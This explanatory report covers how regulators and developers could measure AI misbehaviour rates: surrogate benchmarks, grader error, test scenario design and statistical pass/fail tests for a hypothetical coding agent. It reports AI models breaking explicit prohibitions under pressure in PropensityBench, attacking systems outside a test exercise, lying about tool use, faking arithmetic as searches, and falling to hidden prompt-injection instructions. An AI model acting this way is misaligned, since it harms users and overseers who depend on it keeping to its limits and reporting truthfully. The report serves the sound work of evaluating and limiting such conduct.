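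Regulators still accept surrogates, since waiting for the real outcome can take years. The FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In June 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way, because the drug cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. Only one of the two main trials had suggested that the drug slowed patients' decline, and the FDA's outside advisers had voted against accepting that trial as evidence that it worked. Another drug that clears amyloid, lecanemab, did modestly slow decline in a large trial, so the surrogate may have some value. But patients who took aducanumab had no firm evidence that it would help them.

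### When a benchmark score is a surrogate

A *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, becomes a surrogate when people use its score to predict harm that it doesn't measure. Suppose the coding agent deletes data in 1 of every 20,000 realistic test sessions. That rate is close to a direct measurement of the harm users face. A score on tests with deliberately confusing folders is a surrogate for that rate. xAI similarly used MASK as a surrogate for loss of control.

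The first thing to check is whether the score rises and falls with the rate of misbehaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues checked this for one of OpenAI's stress tests, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They compared successive GPT-5 models on nine kinds of prohibited content. In the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the stress test correctly predicted the direction of the change only seven times, about as often as chance would. Running the new model on a representative sample of earlier conversations gave the right direction 12 times.

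Two cases show that a developer can't assume stress-test results will track failure rates in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the stress test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. For extremist content, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a perfect stress-test score, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Both cases concern prohibited content in a chatbot, so a stress test for deletions might predict real use better or worse.

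Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an AI grader to look for any kind of bad behaviour in replies to 10,000 ordinary public conversations. They compared the resulting ranking of 11 models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

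Ordinary chats might therefore reveal how a model would behave when a lot is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less encouraging explanation, that both scores mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They don't know which explanation is right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly criticise single summary scores because they can mix a model's tendencies with its abilities or refusals. A model might score well on a deletion test because it is careful, because it can't work out the commands or because it refuses the task.

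As a stronger check, CAST suggests changing the score on purpose to see whether the harm changes with it. The developer could train a version of the agent to do better on the confusing folders, assign real sessions at random to the old and new versions, and compare how often users lose data. The new version might delete less, but it might also have learned to ask for confirmation so often that users approve everything without reading. Its test score would then improve without its users being any safer.

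A developer can validate a surrogate measure against actual harm only if the harm happens often enough to count and is mild enough to risk. Nobody could ethically do this for catastrophic loss of control. A limit on a surrogate score for that catastrophe can still be useful as a precaution, but a pass doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is.

### When the grader is wrong

Even a perfect definition has to be applied to millions of sessions, and people can't read them all. Developers therefore use AI graders, which make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine the rate that the tester sees:

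observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the coding agent is at its limit of 1 deletion in 10,000 sessions, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million sessions there are 100 real deletions, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean sessions. The observed rate is therefore about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate, and about 91% of the flags are false. An agent that never deleted anything would still appear to do so in about 10 of every 10,000 sessions, ten times the limit, and would fail.

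A tester who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a set of runs that both people and the grader have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same idea in a pass/fail test, adjusting the limit for the grader's error rates. Here the adjusted limit would be about 10.95 flags per 10,000 sessions. They then set the pass mark below the adjusted limit to allow for chance in the test and uncertainty about the grader, so a small set of human labels makes the test harder to pass.

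This works well when failures are common. In one of their simulations, the limit was 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the AI grader. When the limit is 1 in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on the grader's specificity. At a specificity of 99.90%, the grader would flag an average of 10.00 per 10,000 sessions for a perfect agent and 10.95 for an agent at the limit. But if the specificity were actually 99.91%, it would flag only 9.95 for the agent at the limit, which is fewer than the 10.00 expected for a perfect agent at 99.90%.

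People would have to label about 400,000 clean sessions to estimate the grader's false-flag rate with a standard error of half the limit. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when an AI grader makes the test more powerful than human labels alone. If the agent is at the limit, a grader with 95% sensitivity meets this condition only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 12,000 clean sessions. The grader in the example flags 1 in 1,000, so the tester would do better to use the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

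### Reviewing flagged and unflagged runs

A better use of the grader is to decide which sessions people read. In the example, reviewers would read all 1,095 flagged sessions, confirm 95 deletions and throw out the 1,000 false alarms. The grader's low precision then adds reading time but no longer distorts the result. To find what the grader missed, reviewers would also read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the tester measures the rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all runs. Because the sampling within each group is random, the estimate is valid even if the grader's confidence is badly calibrated.

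Researchers in other fields use similar designs for rare events. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, used a keyword search that flagged a fraction of a percent of the reports. The researchers corrected for classifier error only among the flagged reports, because the correction becomes unstable when the rate is close to zero. They checked a sample of the rest. The people who labelled the reports could not see the probability the model had assigned, so it could not influence them. For the same reason, people reviewing the coding agent's sessions shouldn't know which ones the grader flagged.

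The unflagged sessions are now the main source of uncertainty. About five deletions remain among nearly 999,000 of them, and a modest sample will probably contain none. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged sessions and find no deletions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of missed deletions is still 1 in 10,000, which alone equals the limit. Lowering that bound to a tenth of the limit would take 300,000 sessions.

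Ordinary software can do much of this work for deletions. A program can compare the user's files before and after each session and set aside every session in which nothing disappeared or changed. In the remaining sessions, the only open question is whether the user had given permission. If 5% of sessions remain, the grader would produce about 50 false flags per million sessions instead of 1,000. If reviewers read 6,000 of the remaining unflagged sessions and found no violation, the upper bound on missed deletions would be a quarter of the limit. Without the program, they would have to read 120,000 sessions for the same bound. The program must also cover databases and remote machines, or it will miss some of the most serious losses.

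### Checking graders against people

How often a grader agrees with human reviewers is a poor measure of how well it detects rare behaviour. For an agent exactly at the limit, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers in 9,999 of every 10,000 sessions but miss every deletion. Developers should instead report the grader's sensitivity and its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct.

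*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) shows how to measure these. The researchers gave six raters, some human and some AI, the same material and compared their answers with those of an AI grader. They had deliberately included extra examples of rare categories, so overall accuracy would mostly have reflected their choice of examples. They instead reported precision and sensitivity for each category, and where they needed an average, they used weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

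Even with this approach, it can be hard to find enough violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The study had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its sensitivity estimates had wide confidence intervals. Even with 100 violations, a grader that caught 95 could have a true sensitivity from about 89% to 98%.

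A grader checked on one model may also work less well on the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. For instance, a new coding agent might explain its deletions more persuasively than the old one and fool the grader more often. The tester should therefore check the grader on sessions from the agent under test.

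Graders often agree with each other. This is easier to measure than whether they are right, but it proves less. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced their grader with another OpenAI model, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed places in the ranking. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models, and a second grader from the same company could share that bias. People can disagree, particularly about whether a vague instruction such as "tidy this up" gave permission to delete. The pass/fail rule needs a procedure for settling such cases, and reviewers should apply it before they know whether the agent is close to failing.

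### Grading without the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can show this text to a grader, but outside evaluators usually can't see it. Williams and colleagues measured how much seeing the reasoning improves forecasts. They used public conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. For behaviours such as lying about tools, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. With more models included, Sheahan and Carroll found factors of 3.6 and 4.0.

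These averages hide a large difference between behaviours. For concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a fact, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning. This makes sense because the answer alone may not show that the model was unsure. Another of OpenAI's categories, fabricated facts, applies only when the model's reasoning indicates that what it tells the user is untrue. An outsider who sees only the answer can find the false statement but can't establish that it meets the definition.

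The comparison suggests that regulators should define a behaviour by its visible result where they can, although it tests forecasts and doesn't directly measure how often the grader agrees with people. An outside tester can check whether the coding agent deleted a file without knowing why. If the rule covered only deliberate deletions, the tester would have to see the agent's reasoning and trust that it was complete. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions, and any of these would make a limit on deliberate misbehaviour harder to enforce.

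## Choosing the test scenarios

A model can pass or fail a limit depending on how the tester chose the scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, the model did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

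A misbehaviour rate is an average over a *population* of scenarios, meaning all the situations a tester could draw and how often each one occurs:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of runs in that situation × misbehaviour rate in that situation)

A tester who changes the proportions of different situations in a test can change the measured rate of misbehavior, even if the model's behavior in each situation stays the same. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore has no meaning until the rule specifies which situations it covers and in what proportions.

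### Ordinary use, stress tests and worst-case search

Each population below is used to answer a different question about the imaginary coding agent and supports a different kind of limit. The numbers in the second and third limits are only illustrations.

| Scenarios | Question | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: sessions in the proportions in which users open them | How often will users lose data? | Fewer than 1 deletion in 10,000 sessions |
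| Stress test: situations chosen to provoke deletions | How careful is the agent when a mistake is easy? | Fewer than 1 deletion in 100 runs on a fixed set of confusing folders |
| Worst-case search: any situation an attacker can find | Can somebody make the agent delete data, and how much effort does it take? | No deletion in 1,000 attempts by a specified attacker |

A developer needs a sample of ordinary use to measure how often users will be harmed. But that sample may contain few or no dangerous situations, so it could reveal very little about how the agent handles them. A stress test, which contains many dangerous situations, can support a limit on how the agent behaves in them. It can also show whether a new model is more careful than the last, provided the scenarios stay the same.

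In a worst-case search, the tester chooses each scenario after seeing how the model handled earlier ones. The result depends on the tester's skill and persistence, so a limit has to specify both. OpenAI reports one such result from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material that an agent would read, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimates were 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both would probably be higher with more attempts.

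Searching for worst-case scenarios suits deliberate misuse, because past use is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Someone who discovers a trick that makes the agent delete files can repeat it thousands of times the next day. Accidental deletions don't involve an attacker, so a sample of ordinary use is the natural basis for setting a limit on them.

### A test in which the safe tool never works

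*PropensityBench*, a stress test by Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (November 2025), shows how strongly the design of the scenarios can affect the measured rate of misbehavior. It tested 12 models on 5,874 tasks involving hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts by an AI system to spread or preserve itself. In each task, the agent has two tools that are supposed to achieve the same goal. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause.

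The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so fixing its own request would not help. It can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages urging it to finish the task, each more intense than the last. The senders range from automated notices to company executives. Depending on the task, the messages may threaten a missed deadline, a financial loss, a shortage of computing resources or the agent's own replacement. Others offer the agent more authority or suggest that nobody is checking its actions. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and 12 after each one, so a task can last up to 156 turns. An agent that gives up on the task receives the next message. A single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts as a failure.

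Without pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks on average. By the end of the pressure messages, they had used it in 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rates of the 12 models, but its rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5%.

The researchers then gave the forbidden tools harmless names, changing "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", for example. The tools still did the same things and still carried warnings about their consequences. Under pressure, o3's rate rose to 40.3% and the average to 64.2%. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. The models seem to have known the rule but relied partly on alarming names to decide when to follow it.

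In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) compare the average of 46.9% with the near-zero rate that they say real-world use requires. That comparison is misleading, because neither 46.9% nor 18.6% predicts the rate in real use. Every task, including those without pressure, contains a broken safe tool and a working forbidden one. The 46.9% figure also counts a failure at any point in a long series of messages that few real users would send. And the average weights the four subject areas equally, regardless of how often each comes up in practice.

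As with a trap like Replit's shared database, the rate of misbehavior in real use depends on how often agents meet the situations being tested, and PropensityBench doesn't report how often they do.

The benchmark could also make models look safer than they are in some real situations. Many commands on a programmer's computer can destroy data, and most of these don't come with a warning, so the results with harmless names may be more relevant to the coding agent than those with alarming ones. A regulator could reasonably use both sets of results to limit how often a model breaks an explicit prohibition under pressure, as long as nobody presents them as a measure of the risk to an ordinary user.

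### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can take its scenarios from them. OpenAI published a method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
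3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Fix the instructions for the AI grader, and use the measured rate of each behaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model to work out a budget, corrected one of the figures and then asked for a new total. The simulation keeps everything except the last answer, which the new model writes instead. Because the conversation is real, nobody has to guess what users might ask, and the new model has few clues that it is being tested.

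The third step can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. When the team later simulated that release, its automated search found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

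The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The team included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, outside software that connects to the models, Codex (OpenAI's coding product), temporary chats and conversations with attached files. So the results describe only part of ordinary ChatGPT use.

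Such exclusions would matter a lot for the coding agent, whose users work mostly with files. When OpenAI released an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it did not believe tests in ordinary conversation reflected the model's real-world risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues' Deployment Simulation method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes in prohibited content, while OpenAI's stress test correctly predicted seven. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the stress test in 16.

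It is harder to predict the rate itself, which is what a limit requires. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The results for GPT-5.4 range from very good to very bad, as these examples from Williams and colleagues show:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
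|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

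The team had planned to test its forecasts against that simple assumption for all 20 behaviours, and found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 11 behaviours and worse for nine. Many rates had hardly changed since the previous model, so the old rate was a very good forecast for them. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

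A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best. But the test is most valuable to a regulator when a new model behaves much worse than the old one, and the simulation did better than the alternatives in those cases. If the new model behaves like the old one, and the old one met the limit comfortably, the new one will probably meet it too.

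The errors are large enough to reverse a pass/fail decision. If the limit for calculator hacking had been 10 per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily in the simulation and then exceeded the limit more than threefold in use. A rule could allow for such errors by requiring the simulated rate to be well below the limit. For the coding agent, a safety factor of five would mean a simulated rate below 1 in 50,000 sessions. That would cover most of the errors OpenAI found, but not one as large as the calculator hacking error.

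Very rare behaviours are also hard to measure. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages. A limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions can fall below that rate. If a session contains 50 messages and a failing session contains one deletion, the limit is equivalent to 1 deletion in 500,000 messages. The developer would then need a larger sample or a more efficient way of choosing it.

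### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Any difference between those results and its real behaviour had to come mainly from the simulation, since the model and the conversations were the same. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared this replay with their original one, which had used conversations from GPT-5.2.

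The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, a mismatch the team has since corrected. This is fairly good news, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will do.

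OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. It first replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's conversations, and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tested how well the simulation copied the product, but didn't test a forecast of a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

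A developer that keeps improving its method could avoid a fair check indefinitely, even without meaning to. A rule should require the developer to keep running the old version until it has compared its forecasts with real use. Meanwhile, the developer can use the improved version for the next model.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If both simulations are wrong in the same way, much of the error cancels out. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model has become worse, but the error still matters for an absolute limit. If the simulations halve every rate, the percentage change will be right, but a model that should fail can still pass.

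Conversations also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week than rates varied between models. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the system prompt. The researchers now think that a sample of the most recent conversations would have worked better than their sample, which covered a longer period. A rule should therefore state how old the sample may be. Otherwise, a developer could choose favourable weeks.

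Another drawback of replaying only one reply is that the new model never has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, because the old model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies didn't make the forecasts meaningfully better. It might help more with a coding agent, because one careless command can lead to a much worse one later.

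### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and those results depend on files, servers and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting the new model use the real systems would be dangerous because it might, for example, delete real data.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent ran a command, this simulator wrote a plausible result. The team used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

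- the record of the original session, so that the same command could produce the same result or the same temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results;
- access to network services that allowed it to read information but not change it.

To check the realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistakenly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the same rate as guessing. In OpenAI's later tests, which used a newer judge model, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

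A simulation can look realistic and still leave out the detail that causes the harm. In the Replit incident, the agent's tests shared a live database. If the simulator created a temporary database instead, the agent could run the same command without causing harm. Comparing the rate of misbehaviour in the simulation with the rate in real use is a better check than judging how realistic the simulation looks. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the two rates were close.

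OpenAI's sample also included only sessions where it could recover the state of the code. The missing sessions could be among the most dangerous if they involved remote machines or unusual storage. And employees may use an agent quite differently from the public. OpenAI describes its internal results as an extra signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

### Testing with public conversations

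Outside researchers can't normally see the private conversations that the method needs. Sheahan and Carroll instead tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models.

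The WildChat results were better than the age of the data would suggest. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

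According to Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider measured a rate of 1 in 10,000, the model's true rate could be 1 in 900 or 1 in 110,000. That is precise enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but too imprecise for a pass/fail limit.

The method worked worst for the behaviours most relevant to agents. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviours. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight belong to the group. Sheahan and Carroll must have calculated the two figures differently, but they don't explain how. Their finding that errors were larger for this group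 is more credible than the 37-fold figure, because a separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains almost no work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in the comparison came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat might be an even worse guide to a coding agent's behavior.

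### New uses and rare situations

Past conversations can't show what people will do with a feature that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the developer wants to let the coding agent manage customers' cloud databases for the first time. None of the earlier sessions involves such a database, so the agent could easily stay within its limit in a replay and then cause serious losses. Better models also change how people work, since users may give a more capable agent larger jobs and check its work less often. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

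A limited release can supply the missing sessions. If 10,000 volunteers each opened ten sessions a day with the new feature, the developer would have 700,000 sessions after a week. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, about 70 of those sessions would involve a deletion, so the volunteers would need reliable backups. The volunteers might be more careful than later customers, but their sessions would still be far better evidence than a replay of work without databases. Until the developer has those sessions, a pass should cover only the uses in the sample.

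Some situations occur in past sessions but are too rare for an ordinary sample to include many of them. Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, in which the tester divides the sessions into groups, tests more sessions from the dangerous groups and then corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose 2% of the coding agent's sessions involve cleaning up files. The agent deletes user data in 40 of every 10,000 of these sessions and in 0.1 of every 10,000 others. Its overall rate, per 10,000 sessions, is:

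0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9

The agent is therefore just under the limit of 1. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would include only about 2,000 clean-up sessions and about eight deletions in them. If the tester took 50,000 sessions from each group instead, the clean-up sessions would produce about 200 deletions. The raw result would be roughly 20 deletions per 10,000 sessions, but multiplying each group's rate by its true share of sessions and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.9. In this example, the estimate would be about as precise as one from a random sample four times as large.

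The correction is only as accurate as the session shares it uses. If clean-up work made up 3% of sessions rather than 2%, the overall rate would be about 1.3 per 10,000 and the agent should fail, even though its behavior would be the same. A developer that wanted to pass could achieve more by arguing about the 2% figure than by improving the agent.

### Who should control the scenarios

The developer has the best data and the strongest reason to use it selectively. It could leave out business customers because their contracts protect their data, or sessions with attachments because its software can't process them, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT sample. Each exclusion may be justified, but if the excluded users have more valuable data or more complicated systems, the measured rate will be too low.

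A regulator doing the whole job would have to collect millions of private conversations, including company code and passwords, and keep the collection up to date. Public data would avoid this, and Sheahan and Carroll encourage developers to check open datasets against their private records so that outsiders know how far to trust the open data. But for coding agents, a useful dataset would have to include people's files and the state of their machines, which few companies would agree to publish.

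A better arrangement would divide the work. The regulator would decide which sessions count, how recent they must be and how to calculate each group's share. The developer would keep the data, and an independent auditor would draw the sample and run the test on the developer's computers. The auditor would need to read only the sessions that required human review, with personal details removed.

The auditor should also publish the share of all sessions that the sample couldn't represent, with the reasons. If privacy rules and technical problems excluded 40% of the coding agent's sessions, a rate of 1 in 20,000 in the other 60% would not be enough for a pass, because the agent would still exceed the limit overall if it deleted data in more than about 1 in 5,700 of the excluded sessions.

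## The statistical test and how many runs it needs

Suppose the auditor has drawn a fair sample of sessions, reviewers catch every deletion, and the coding agent completes 10,000 runs without one. An agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would also have no deletions about 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the agent is under the limit. The auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs to reach the usual standard of 95% confidence, and a test that also gives a safe agent a good chance of passing needs far more runs.

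### The upper confidence bound

If an agent's true misbehaviour rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of k or fewer failures in n runs is:

P(k or fewer) = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p<sup>i</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − i</sup>

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. The probability falls as p rises, because a worse agent is less likely to have so few failures. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%.

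*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI graders, includes a short proof that the bound is lower than the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The bound is too low only if the agent did so well that, at its true rate, it would do as well or better less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the bound exact because the proof doesn't depend on an approximation that needs a large sample.

If there are no failures, the sum has only one term:

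(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Under this shortcut, called the *rule of three*, n runs with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the shortcut requires 30,000 clean runs and the exact formula requires 29,956. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula partly because it works at other levels of confidence. The coding agent would need 23,025 clean runs at 90% confidence and 46,050 at 99%.

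Drug researchers use the rule of three to plan safety studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, the researchers planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive it.

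A clean result also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for misbehavior. When a report lists no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If an agent deleted files outside the project folder and the testers checked only inside it, 29,956 runs could appear clean.

### Who bears the uncertainty

A rule could require either the measured rate or its upper bound to be below the limit. Requiring the upper bound to be below it is much stricter. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the test has 100,000 runs, an agent could delete data up to nine times and still pass on the measured rate, but at most four times to pass on the upper bound.

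| True rate | Chance of passing if the measured rate must be below the limit | Chance of passing if the upper bound must be below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (half the limit) | 97% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) | 46% | 3% |
| 1.2 in 10,000 (20% above the limit) | 24% | 0.8% |

If the rule uses the measured failure rate, users bear most of the uncertainty, since an agent 20% over the limit has almost a one in four chance of release. Using the upper bound shifts the uncertainty to the developer, who may have to hold back an agent that fails half as often as the limit allows. Feng and colleagues take this second approach to certification. A model passes their test only if the results are strong enough to reject the assumption that its failure rate is at or above the limit.

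The choice also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. A small test gives a bad agent a better chance of passing by luck if the limit is on the measured rate. If the limit is on the upper bound, the developer has a reason to pay for more runs, because no result from 1,000 can pass.

A regulator could go further in the developer's favour and fail an agent only when the test shows that its rate is above the limit. At 95% confidence, failing an agent would take at least 16 deletions in 100,000 runs. An agent whose true rate is 50% over the limit would pass 57% of the time. That standard of proof may suit a decision to fine a company, but it would let many unsafe models onto the market.

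### Giving safe models a fair chance

Requiring 29,956 clean runs keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% for an agent exactly at the limit, but it also rejects many agents that are well below it. An agent that deletes data in 1 of 20,000 sessions, half the limit, would average 1.5 deletions over the test and have only a 22% chance of passing. An agent with a deletion rate one-tenth of the limit would still fail about a quarter of the time.

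The remedy is to run a longer test and allow some failures. Under every plan in this table, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The run counts after the first row are approximate.

| Deletions allowed | Runs | Chance of passing at half the limit | At a fifth of the limit | At a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
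| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

An *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true rate. An ideal test would pass every agent below the limit and fail every agent above it, so its curve would drop straight from 100% to 0% at the limit. The curve for the plan that allows no deletions falls gradually. A perfect agent always passes, but the chance of passing is 74% at a tenth of the limit, 22% at half the limit, 5% at the limit and 0.25% at twice the limit.

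The curve for the plan with 12 deletions is almost flat at first, and an agent at a third of the limit still has a 98% chance of passing. That chance then falls to 82% at half the limit, 47% at two thirds and 5% at the limit. At 1.5 times the limit, it is about 0.03%, compared with 1.1% under the shorter plan. The longer test is therefore better both at passing safe agents and at rejecting those clearly above the limit.

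The extra power would help developers most directly, but it also protects users. Suppose developers submit 100 agents, half of them exactly at the limit and half twice as safe. The plan with no deletions would pass on average 2.5 of the agents at the limit and 11 of the safer ones, so about 18% of the approved agents would be at the limit. With the longer plan, the share would be about 6%. Because this share also depends on the test's power and on which models developers submit, a 95% confidence level doesn't mean that 95% of the models that pass are safe.

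A test needs many runs to reliably pass an agent that is only slightly better than required. An agent that misbehaves at two thirds of the limit would need about half a million runs to have an 82% chance of passing. The developer can reduce the number of runs needed by making the agent safer before testing it. A regulator should therefore specify a misbehaviour rate below the limit, such as half the limit, and the chance of passing that the test should give an agent at that rate.

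For the coding agent, 194,400 runs is manageable, since users open that many sessions in about 28 minutes. If each run cost a dollar, the test would still cost $194,400, excluding human review.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

The calculations so far assume that the runs are independent. A developer might instead write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times, for a total of 30,000 runs. But if the agent handles a folder safely once, it will probably do so again, so a second run on that folder adds less information than a run on a different one.

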